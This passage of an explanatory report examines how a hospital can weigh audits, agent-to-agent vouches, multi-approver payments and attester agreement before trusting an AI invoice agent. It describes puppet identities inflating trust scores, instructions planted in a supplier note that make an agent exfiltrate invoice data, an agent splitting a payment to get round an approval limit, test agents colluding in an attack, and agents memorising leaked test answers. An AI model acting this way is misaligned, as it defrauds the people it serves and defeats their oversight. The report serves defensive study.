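| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could miss |
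|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps in the company's documents | Differences between the documents and actual practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Carelessness, and favourable results that the company selected | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
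| 3: high | Several years, with costs of several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major training runs that the company hid | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, and collusion between several parties |
| 4: very high | Continuous, with costs of several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The last column of the scale is the most useful. At level 1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them, so the hospital should not treat their report as a check on whether the company is lying. At level 2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use.

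Independence requirements also become stricter at higher levels. Level 1 auditors only have to disclose ordinary conflicts of interest. Level 2 imposes waiting periods on staff who move between auditor and company, and requires auditors to spread their income over several clients. Level 3 bars the audited company from paying the auditor. Level 4 requires several mutually independent teams, surprise inspections and hardware attestation.

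In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only level 1 was achievable immediately, that level 2 could follow by mid-2026, and that the two highest levels would take until at least 2027. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all leading developers and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced.

The scale is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as Duflo and colleagues tested the audits in Gujarat. Its lists of what each level can find are expert judgements, not measured detection rates. Some contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if developers adopted the scale. Still, the limits it describes are reasonable, and contributors who only wanted to promote audits would have had little reason to write that level 1 can't detect deliberate concealment.

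An operator like Larch could not afford even the lowest level, which would cost several times the £40,000 that Larch stands to gain from the hospital's contract. A narrower test of one agent on one kind of work should be much cheaper, and every hospital that uses the agent could share the cost. Brundage and colleagues suggest that business customers in high-stakes industries could pay auditors, to make them less dependent on the companies they examine. They also suggest funding from insurers, regulators or an industry levy, but do not recommend any one of these because there is little evidence about which works best.

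### What makes a certificate hard to obtain falsely

When the hospital next commissions or accepts an audit, it can look for these features:

- The hospital or another outside party chooses the auditor and fixes the fee in advance. Both were part of the package that reduced false readings in Gujarat by about 80%, and they remove the auditor's reason to please Larch.
- The fee is high enough to pay for the tests. Auditors in Gujarat were charging less than the measurements cost, and Delve's alleged $6,000 offer should have prompted a buyer to ask how many hours the auditor would spend.
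- Someone else repeats a random share of the tests, and the auditor can't predict which. For the invoice agent, a second firm could rerun one batch in five with new invoices and compare the error rates.
- Some applicants fail. The hospital can ask the auditor how many of its reports last year contained exceptions or an unfavourable opinion, and be wary if the answer is none.
- The report contains details that could only be about Larch's agent, such as the hash of the version tested, the number of invoices and a description of each error. An auditor could not reuse such a report for 493 other customers by changing the name and logo.
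- The auditor had enough access to check what Larch told it. If it relied on Larch's written statements, as auditors largely do at level 1, the hospital should treat those parts of the report as Larch's own claims.

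## Can other agents vouch for an agent?

An audit of Larch's agent would take weeks and cost money, while the three vouches from other agents cost the hospital nothing. The signature on a vouch shows whose key signed it, but the hospital still has to decide how far to trust the signer's opinion, which is hard if it has never dealt with the signer.

The hospital can look at who vouches for the signer. Suppose it trusts its bank's agent, which vouches for a bookkeeping agent, which in turn vouches for Larch's. Engineers draw this as a *graph*, in which each agent is a point and each vouch is an arrow from the signer to the agent it supports, usually weighted by the strength of the vouch. A formula then turns the paths from the hospital to Larch's agent into a score.

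Chains of vouches resemble certificate chains, but each vouch is a judgement, whereas each certificate confirms whose key it is. An agent can be excellent at bookkeeping and still be a poor judge of other agents, so trust should shrink with every step in the chain.

### EigenTrust

In 2003 Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina of Stanford University published EigenTrust, a method for file-sharing networks where some users were distributing corrupt files. Each member subtracts its bad dealings with every other member from its good ones, and counts any negative result as zero. It then divides the results by their total, so that its opinions add up to 1 and it can't gain influence by exaggerating. The network calculates everyone's score in rounds:

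new score of *j* = (1 − *a*) × sum over all members *i* of (score of *i* × *i*'s opinion of *j*) + *a* × *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼ is *j*'s share of the starting trust, which is zero for all but a few members. The number *a* sets how much trust returns to those members in each round.

Suppose there are three agents, belonging to the bank, a bookkeeper and a courier. Only the bank's agent is trusted from the start, and *a* is 0.1. The bank's agent has had eight good dealings with the bookkeeper's and two with the courier's, so its opinions of them are 0.8 and 0.2. The bookkeeper's agent splits its trust equally between the other two, and the courier's gives all of its trust to the bank's.

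| Round | Bank | Bookkeeper | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Once the scores settle | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

The courier's score in round 2, for example, is 0.9 × (0.10 × 0.2 + 0.72 × 0.5) = 0.34.

Suppose two puppets join and vouch only for each other. If all five agents start with an equal share of trust and none returns to the bank, the puppets begin with 40% and keep it by passing it back and forth. Ninety-seven puppets would keep 97%. If all trust starts with the bank's agent instead, the puppets stay at zero because nobody gives them any. This is why EigenTrust needs members who are trusted from the start.

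It also needs those members to be hard to fool. If the bank's agent gives one of the two puppets 10% of its trust, the pair ends up with 30% of all the trust in the network, more than the bookkeeper's 22%, because trust that reaches them leaks out only slowly. Adding more puppets would not raise the 30%, so the attacker's success depends on winning over the bank's agent.

### One party with many identities

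*Sybil identities* are false identities that one party controls and passes off as independent. In 2002, John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can pose as many parties, except under unrealistic conditions.

He considers someone on a network who can tell strangers apart only by making each of them do a task that uses up resources, such as solving a puzzle. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. If the puzzles don't all arrive at the same time, the attacker can reuse one computer and pass as any number of members. Vouching doesn't solve this. If the network admits anyone with vouches from three existing members, an attacker who has three false identities inside can use them to vouch for as many more as the attacker wants.

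A network can therefore appoint an authority, such as a certificate issuer, or make identities expensive. Many designs for agents are meant to work without an authority, so they rely on expensive identities or on a few members trusted from the start.

### Ten puppets and one deceived member

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, propose a system in which agents publish signed vouches for one another's abilities, each with a weight from 0 to 1. The value of a path is the product of its weights, halved once for every step. The formula then combines the paths:

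trust = 1 − (1 − value of path 1) × (1 − value of path 2) × …

This is the right way to combine independent pieces of evidence. Suppose every vouch has a weight of 0.9 and Larch has deceived one member the hospital trusts. That member vouches for Larch's puppets, which vouch for Larch's agent. Each path has three steps, so its value is 0.5³ × 0.9³ ≈ 0.09.

| Who vouches for Larch's agent | Hospital's trust in it |
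|---|---|
| The hospital itself | 0.45 |
| The deceived member directly | 0.20 |
| One puppet | 0.09 |
| Ten puppets | 0.62 |
| Fifty puppets | 0.99 |

Ten puppets earn Larch's agent more trust than a direct vouch from the hospital would. The formula counts the hospital's trust in the deceived member ten times, once for each path, though the hospital vouched for that member only once. Counting that trust once would give 0.40, and no number of puppets could raise the result above 0.45. Even 0.40 is too high, because that calculation still counts the ten puppets as separate witnesses.

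Larsen and Moghaddam have two replies. One is to charge for each identity, at 1,000 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) in their tests. Ten puppets would then cost 10,000 satoshis, or $10 if a bitcoin is worth $100,000. That won't deter an operator who stands to gain £40,000. They acknowledge that the price only discourages false identities, and that five of them reach a trust of 0.48 for 5,000 satoshis.

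The other reply is that shared steps cause only a small error. They calculate that two two-step paths that share one step overstate trust by at most 1/16, or about 0.06. But that bound applies only to such a pair. With ten three-step paths, the error is at least 0.21, with trust calculated as 0.62 instead of 0.40. They have not measured the error in practice.

### Limiting trust at the boundary

Other designs limit how much trust can flow from established members to newcomers. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026), an individual draft and not an adopted internet standard, describes one such design. Both parties to a transaction sign a record of it, and these records form a graph. A program then calculates the *maximum flow* from a set of trusted "seed" members to an agent, which is the most trust that can pass between them given the limit on each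 link. If no trust can reach an agent from the seeds, its score is zero, even if it has a long and clean history.

This stops a closed ring of puppets completely. It also limits the damage if one puppet gets through. Suppose the bank is the only seed and has had 100 dealings, two of them with one of Larch's puppets. At most 2% of the bank's trust can reach Larch's agent, whether Larch has one puppet behind that link or 1,000. The draft also multiplies the score by a factor that rises with the number of partners an agent has dealt with, but the factor reaches its maximum at five partners, and Larch can supply five puppets.

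The flow rule also has weaknesses. Every dealing adds the same weight, regardless of its value or outcome, so Larch could strengthen its connection to the bank by making many tiny purchases from it. Anyone who takes over a seed can connect it to any puppet they like. Iftode recommends using several seeds and watching them for unusual dealings. Honest agents with few connections also score badly. As the draft's formulas stand, even a well-connected agent can't score above a third unless it is a seed, because its score is one third of a number that never exceeds 1.

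If both parties must sign each record, as with the receipts in Figuera's scheme, Larch can't invent dealings with the bank. But two puppets can still sign records of dealings that never took place, and their signatures will be valid.

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a protocol, developed by Kroehl's own company, that also uses records with two signatures. The protocol looks for clusters in the graph of endorsements to judge whether members are independent, and limits the weight of any one member or cluster. This would catch careless colluders, but a patient attacker who controls two groups of members could keep them from endorsing each other, so that they look like separate clusters.

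Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, use the flow limit to cap losses instead of producing a score:

1. Each link from one agent to another has a capacity in money.
2. A payment goes ahead only if the paths from payer to payee have enough free capacity, which the payment then reserves.
3. If the payer is satisfied, the capacity becomes free again. If not, it is gone for good.

Suppose honest agents have only two links to a dishonest group, each with a capacity of £10. The group can take at most £20 through them, even if its members extend one another £1,000 of capacity. In simulations with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit. Admitting a typical payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21. For the hospital, a limit on losses may be more useful than a score. But it could make large payments only through links with large capacities, and a dishonest operator would try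 to obtain such links.

### Ratings in the ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating agents on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and soon spread to other blockchains. An agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it, but anyone else can, and they don't have to show that they have used it.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, which covered more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback. Only 3% to 15% of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. To look for false reviewers, the researchers traced who first funded each reviewer's account and grouped reviewers who shared a funder.

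| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers whose funding links them to others | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of scored feedback from those reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing it | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

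Shared funding doesn't prove that reviewers are fake. One firm could run several honest reviewers, and customers of the same currency exchange might look linked. But some of the groups are hard to explain as honest. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts were never active again. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 pieces of feedback about 312 agents.

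Among agents that also had other feedback, the linked reviewers raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Lowering a score can be as easy as raising it, because the registries accept almost any number as a rating and their built-in summary is a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

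The standard's designers expected others to filter the feedback before using it, and warned that an unfiltered average was easy to manipulate. But no filter was widely used when Xiong and colleagues did their study. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations but little real activity. If Larch showed the hospital a perfect score from one of these registries, the hospital should give it almost no weight, because an operator with a bad agent could buy the same score for less than a dollar.

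Genuine customers can also give misleading ratings if the agents they rate can rate them back. Xiong and colleagues didn't report how often agents traded praise, but eBay had this problem with human users. Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser found that 99.1% of buyers' comments in their sample of early eBay sales were positive. Sellers could retaliate against a complaint with one of their own until 2008, when eBay stopped them from leaving negative feedback for buyers.

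### Making false vouches expensive

Payments are harder to fake than ratings, as long as the money leaves the attacker's control. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) bases its ratings on 66 million payments made through x402, a standard that lets programs pay for web services. To rate agents for the hospital, the system would start with the suppliers the hospital already pays, find their other customers, and see which agents those customers pay. A customer's influence depends on how much it has spent with the hospital's suppliers. Larch could create 1,000 false customers, but they would have no influence until they spent real money with those suppliers.

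The researchers tested the ratings by predicting which new provider each of 813 buyers would pay next. Their best formula ranked the right provider first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for ranking providers by number of customers. In simulated attacks, pushing a false provider up the rankings cost 20% of what the buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% under a common method that counts shared customers.

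However, the payments came to $6.1 million from about 163,000 buyers, or $37 each, so at 20%, misleading an average buyer might cost only about $7. The test also measured whom buyers paid, not whether they were happy with the work. The method assumes that the attacker controls none of the suppliers the buyer already uses. The researchers work for Circle, which has an interest in making x402 payments useful because it issues the digital currency that most of them use.

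Alternatively, a voucher could put down a deposit and lose it if the vouch proves false. Xiong and colleagues recommend something similar for ERC-8004, with deposits that reviewers forfeit after a successful dispute. This deters a dishonest voucher only if the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it exceeds the gain. If Larch gains £40,000 and a false vouch has a 25% chance of exposure, Larch's puppets would have to put down more than £160,000 between them. Honest vouchers would have to put down the same amount, which at 5% interest would cost them £8,000 a year, so few would vouch for Larch as a favour.

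Deposits on an agent's own conduct have the same drawback. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows in an economic model that such deposits make cheating less attractive but can also make honest work more expensive, which affects how much effort the agent puts in. In both cases, somebody also has to decide when an agent has failed or a vouch was false. Leaving that decision to one trusted judge gives the network a central authority again, and putting it to a vote lets puppets take part.

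### Records built on easy tasks

An honest vouch from a real customer can still be about the wrong work. Suppose Larch's agent has paid 500 invoices of £10 each to regular suppliers. These are so simple that even an unfit agent botches only one in 500, compared with one in 100 in the earlier example. An unfit agent would then pay all 500 without a mistake 37% of the time, and a fit agent 61% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a clean record falls from about 92 to 1.65.

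A dishonest operator can deliberately do small, easy jobs well until someone trusts it with a large one, then take the money and return under a new name. Gatta and colleagues point out that a good reputation discourages this because it is worth keeping, but also encourages it because it attracts larger sums to steal. Suppose Larch earns £1,000 a month from honest work and would need six months to rebuild its reputation under another name. Cheating would gain it £40,000 and cost it about £6,000 in lost income, plus the cost of starting again.

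Their model describes a reputation by how good the ratings are and how much evidence supports them. Neither number measures how difficult the work was, so the hospital has to find that out separately. Vouches in NostrAgent do name the ability they refer to. Ramji and colleagues' ratings count the money paid as well as the number of payments, so by value 500 invoices of £10 count for much less than one of £40,000. The most useful vouch would come from a customer that had trusted Larch's agent with invoices as large and complicated as the hospital's.

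### Whether agents are independent witnesses

Vouches from three agents are stronger evidence than a vouch from one only if the three could have reached different conclusions. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The research organisation METR reported that the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had been exchanging messages.

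Nobody was using those agents as references, and agents from one test at one company are more alike than agents from different firms. About 500 of them didn't join the attack. But if the 700 that did had signed vouches for one another, a formula like NostrAgent's would have counted each signature as separate evidence, even though the agents had been in contact and had taken part in the same attack.

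In another incident in 2026, an agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Humans have used this method too. In 2022, several accounts that investigators believe are false complained that the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, was working too slowly, and urged him to share control. The contributor who gained that control later added a hidden way into the software, which an engineer discovered in March 2024. An agent can write as many of these complaints as its operator wants, in different styles and at very little cost.

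The hospital should therefore find out who operates the three agents that vouched for Larch's agent. If Larch runs them, their vouches are self-reports. If three unrelated firms run them, the hospital can ask each firm for bank records of its dealings with Larch and the size of the largest invoice. It should also ask which models the agents use, because agents that share a model may overlook the same mistakes.

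## What does requiring several approvals add?

The vouches, the certificate and the audit report all concern Larch's agent in general. The hospital can also get evidence about individual payments by having its own managers approve them. An approval shows only that somebody agreed to the payment, not that the agent is reliable. But if managers look closely at every large payment, even an unreliable agent can do only limited damage, so the hospital needs less evidence about the agent.

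Suppose the agent wants to pay £84,000 for an ultrasound scanner. Larch's audit report assumes that customers review payments above £10,000, so the hospital gives this job to five managers and requires any three of them to approve. This is *k-of-n approval*, with *k* = 3 and *n* = 5:

1. The agent drafts an instruction with the amount, the supplier's account number and the invoice number.
2. Each manager who agrees signs a hash of exactly that instruction.
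3. The bank checks the signatures and pays once it has three from different managers.

Because the instruction includes the account and invoice numbers, the approvals cover only this payment to this account.

### Sharing one key

Some systems accept only one signature. A *threshold signature* lets several approvers produce it together, although no single party ever holds the whole key. In the earlier toy version of RSA, the secret key was 7 and the signature on a hash of 4 was 16. Suppose three managers hold the shares 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7:

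1. The first manager raises the hash to the power of 1 and gets 4.
2. The second raises it to the power of 2 and gets 16.
3. The third raises it to the power of 4, which gives 256, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 25.
4. Someone multiplies the three results, which gives 1,600, and divides by 33. The remainder is 16, the same signature that the whole key produces.

Nobody had to reveal a share. In real systems the shares are huge random numbers, and the managers' devices can create them jointly, so the whole key never exists in one place.

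In this toy version, all three managers must take part. To let any three of five sign, engineers use a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Each manager holds one point on a secret parabola, and the key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. Three points determine a parabola, so any three managers have enough information to sign. Any two managers learn nothing about the key, because a parabola through their two points could cross the axis at any height.

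The bank usually can't tell from a threshold signature which managers took part, so the hospital has to record that itself. Splitting the key among managers protects only against theft, and three managers who misunderstand a payment can still sign it.

### The odds of a wrong approval, and the price

Suppose each of the five managers approves a bad payment 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Exactly three approve it in 0.81% of cases (10 possible trios × 0.1³ × 0.9²), four in 0.045% and all five in 0.001%, so at least three approve it in 0.86% of cases.

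Extra approvals also hold up good payments. Suppose each manager signs a good payment on the same day 80% of the time, and is otherwise away or wants more information:

| Approvals required, out of five | Bad payments that go through | Good payments approved the same day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 73.7% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 32.8% |

With these numbers, requiring three of five approvals produces fewer errors of both kinds than relying on a single manager, who would approve 10% of bad payments and hold up 20% of good ones. Accepting any one of the five is worse than relying on a single manager, because a bad payment then needs only the least careful manager's approval. Requiring all five means waiting for the slowest. If they reply after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 26 hours, three approvals take 4 hours and five take 26.

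### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required at least three signatures, and its signers reviewed transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe. Investigators have pieced together this sequence:

1. On 4 February, attackers compromised the laptop of a Safe developer, according to Safe's preliminary account in heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*.
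2. On 19 February, they appear to have altered Safe's page. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, found that it went on working normally except when Bybit's signers used it.
3. On 21 February, Bybit began a routine transfer out of the wallet. The page showed the signers the transfer they expected, but sent their signing devices an instruction that would give the attackers control of the wallet.
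4. The signers approved it. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last.
5. The attackers submitted the signed instruction themselves and emptied the wallet.

Zhou had logged on to approve what looked like a routine transaction. Thirty minutes later his chief financial officer called to tell him about the theft, according to The Star's *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025).

The signatures were genuine, but the signers were misinformed about what they were signing. Neither a threshold signature nor two more signers looking at the same page would have helped. The 0.86% figure applies only if approvers err independently, and here one altered page misled all of them.

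Their signing devices did give them a second view of the transaction. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou said he had not checked the data on his. American Banker also quotes him as complaining that with such transfers "it doesn't exactly show the destination; it shows a lot of code". Rivas and colleagues compared how the genuine and altered requests would have looked on such a device and found them easy to confuse. Bybit had also approved an instruction of the same unusual type in January. A careful signer could have caught the difference, but only by knowing which technical field to check.

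Two security firms that Bybit hired, Sygnia and Verichains, found no sign of a break-in to Bybit's own systems, and Sygnia traced the cause to Safe's. Bybit had an interest in that conclusion, but DL News reported that Safe confirmed it. The reconstruction still has some gaps because the attackers deleted their software from the developer's laptop.

### When the agent writes what the approvers read

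The Bybit attackers needed more than two weeks to get control of what the signers saw. An agent often has that control from the start, because it writes the request for approval. Larch's agent might send all five managers the message "Scanner delivered, invoice matches the order, please approve £84,000". If none of them checks anything else, their signatures add little evidence to the agent's self-report.

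An accurate request can also leave out facts the approver needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. Instructions planted in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so an approver can't tell from the request that sending the file would break the user's rule.

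The same problem arises when requests show computer commands instead of their effects. A user who approves a command to run a script also approves whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge.

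### How carefully people approve

People also stop reading requests they see too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to permission requests.

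Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If five of these testers had judged the command independently, at least three would have approved it about 98% of the time. A single tester would have approved it 86% of the time, so requiring three approvals out of five would have been worse than asking one tester. A three-of-five rule makes a wrong approval more likely when independent approvers are each wrong more than half the time.

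Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. Managers about to spend £84,000 of their hospital's money would presumably take more care.

People did better in a study with no such commercial interest, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to decide on every action still approved 40% of the seven. They let the agent call an airport far more often (88%) than post publicly that the user was travelling (21%), so they weren't simply approving everything.

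NIST calls the problem "consent fatigue" and compares it to an attack on sign-in systems, in which a thief with a stolen password keeps sending login requests to the owner's phone until the owner approves one. An agent that asks for approval too often could have the same effect unintentionally. NIST adds that approvals given out of habit no longer provide the accountability they were meant to provide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or reassure them with harmless-looking summaries.

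### Showing approvers the real action

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps. They had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
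| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. The 95% interval for the added effect of the arrangement runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more.

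Extra approvers would have helped with the last display but not with the short description. With the short description, one approval had a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 (91.7% ÷ 55.0%). Requiring three approvals out of five would have left the ratio at 1.7, even if the approvers' mistakes were independent. With the last display, one approval had a ratio of about 3.6, and requiring three of five would have raised it to about 10 under the same assumption. The hospital should therefore improve what its managers see before it adds more of them.

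In this design, the facts come from a separate program that records what the agent does and never reads the agent's own description of it. The volunteers saw correct facts, but in a separate test the program found only 89% of 120 violations, and an approver would get no warning about the rest. If Larch runs the program, the display is a self-report again. For the scanner, the bank's app could show the name on the receiving account and whether the hospital has paid it before, taking both from the instruction the bank is about to carry out.

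Rivas and colleagues make a similar recommendation after the Bybit hack. A signing device that displays the transaction in readable form can protect signers even if attackers fully control their computers.

### Giving approvers different sources

Even a good display can fail, so the managers shouldn't all depend on it. One could phone the supplier on the number in the hospital's contract, another could ask the radiology department whether the scanner has arrived, and a third could compare the account number with earlier invoices. A fraudster would then have to deceive three separate sources. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* also recommends validating each transaction through several independent channels, but this is advice based on one theft, not a measured result.

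One of the checks can be automatic. Rivas and colleagues suggest that a separate service comparing each transaction with fixed rules might have stopped the Bybit theft. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only 6 that it missed. A rule such as "never pay an account whose details changed this month" is much simpler than Anthropic's check, and it doesn't become less reliable over hundreds of payments.

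### Asking less often

Reserving approval for rare, high-stakes steps should leave people with more attention for each one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that, in a model that assumes reviewers tire, sending them every action can be less safe than sending them a few. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment is some evidence for this assumption.

Yan's results are a reason not to expect too much from this. Another group of participants first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly postponed the decisions. Fewer requests did not make them more careful, although even 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

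NIST mentions another approach, in which the user approves a "flight plan" for the whole task in advance. The user then considers one substantial question instead of dozens of small ones. The approval has to lapse if the agent changes the plan, or the hospital will repeat the MCPoison flaw, in which an old approval covered new contents.

An agent can also get round an approval threshold by splitting a payment. Larch's agent could divide the £84,000 into nine payments of about £9,300, none of which would need a manager's approval. It might do this without dishonest intent, because someone had refused the larger payment. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described an agent that responded to several refusals by trying another approach. The hospital should therefore apply its £10,000 limit to the total paid to each supplier over a month, and have the bank enforce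 it.

The hospital can also test its managers as Anthropic tested its participants, by occasionally sending them a false request that the bank has orders not to pay. Over a year, these tests would provide a measured error rate to replace the invented 10%. They would also show whether the managers tend to approve the same false requests, in which case they are probably relying on the same source.

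## How much should agreement among attesters raise confidence?

Suppose three outside firms test Larch's invoice agent for the hospital and sign statements that it is fit for the job. Each firm signs for 95% of fit agents and 10% of unfit ones, like the outside party in the earlier example. One signature raises the hospital's confidence from 50% to 90.5%. How much the other two add depends on whether the firms make their mistakes independently.

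### Three independent signatures

The firms are independent if one firm's mistake about an agent makes another firm's mistake no more likely. Their probabilities then multiply, so all three sign for a fit agent 85.7% of the time (0.95³) and for an unfit one 0.1% of the time (0.1³). The likelihood ratio is 857 (9.5³), which raises the hospital's confidence to 99.9%. NostrAgent's formula for combining vouches also assumes independence.

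### One cause behind several false signatures

Now suppose that all three firms use the same test invoices, and that the answers have leaked. One unfit agent in 20 has memorised them and passes all three tests. Each firm still signs for 10% of unfit agents, so its record looks the same as before, but half of its false signatures now come from the leak.

Call the probability of this common cause *c*, which is 0.05 here. Let *h* be the probability that a firm signs for a fit agent, 0.95, and *g* the probability that it signs for an unfit agent that has not seen the answers. Since each firm signs for 10% of unfit agents in total,

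*c* + (1 − *c*) × *g* = 0.10

which makes *g* 0.0526. The ratio for *n* signatures then follows in three steps:

1. If the agent is fit, all *n* firms sign with probability *h*ⁿ.
2. If it is unfit, either it has memorised the answers (probability *c*) and all the firms sign, or it has not (probability 1 − *c*) and all *n* firms make separate mistakes (probability *g*ⁿ).
3. Dividing the first by the second gives

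likelihood ratio = *h*ⁿ ÷ (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *g*ⁿ)

The table shows the ratio, with the hospital's resulting confidence in brackets. The middle column assumes a rarer leak that affects one unfit agent in 100, but each firm still signs for 10% of unfit agents overall.

| Signatures | Independent firms | Common cause of 1% | Common cause of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 (90.5%) | 9.5 (90.5%) | 9.5 (90.5%) |
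| 2 | 90 (98.9%) | 50 (98.0%) | 17.1 (94.5%) |
| 3 | 857 (99.9%) | 80 (98.8%) | 17.1 (94.5%) |
| 5 | 77,378 (99.999%) | 77 (98.7%) | 15.5 (93.9%) |

If 5% of unfit agents have memorised the answers, a third signature adds almost nothing. Of the unfit agents that two firms have already signed for, 95% have memorised the answers, and they will also pass a third firm's test if it uses the same invoices.

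The ratio cannot exceed 1/*c*, because *h*ⁿ is at most 1 and the denominator is at least *c*. If *c* is 5%, the limit is 20, and a hospital that starts at 50% confidence can't get beyond 95.2% however many firms sign. The ratio could reach 857 only if the common cause were rarer than 1 in 857.

A firm that writes its own invoices would raise confidence much more than another firm that uses the leaked set. If its mistakes are independent, its signature multiplies the 17.1 from the first two firms by 9.5, giving 163 and a confidence of 99.4%.

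Security arguments sometimes overlook a single cause that can make several protections fail together. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) proposes several layers of protection for agents. Its proof puts an upper bound on the chance of a successful attack by multiplying together the chances that each layer misses it, which assumes that the layers are independent. Under that assumption, five layers that each catch 80% of attacks would together miss only 0.03%. But if a stolen administrator password disables all five layers in 1% of attacks, at least 1% of attacks will get through.

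### When an attester refuses

A firm refuses to sign for 5% of fit agents and 90% of unfit ones, so a refusal divides the odds by 18. If the firms are independent, two signatures and one refusal multiply the odds by 5 (9.5 × 9.5 ÷ 18), which gives a confidence of 83%. That is lower than the 90.5% from a single signature, because a refusal lowers the odds more than a signature raises them.

The leaked test changes this result. An agent that had memorised the answers would have passed all three tests, so a refusal rules out memorisation. Two signatures and one refusal then give 94.8% confidence, slightly more than three signatures do. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) describes this effect more generally. If attesters' judgements are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones, a unanimous approval can be weaker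 evidence than a divided one.

The hospital should ask why the third firm refused rather than start looking for firms that disagree, since the 94.8% depends on the leak working every time. If the firm refused because the agent paid an invoice twice, the hospital has learned something the other firms missed. If it refused because Larch was late with the paperwork, the refusal is hardly evidence about the agent.

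### Signatures chosen by the operator

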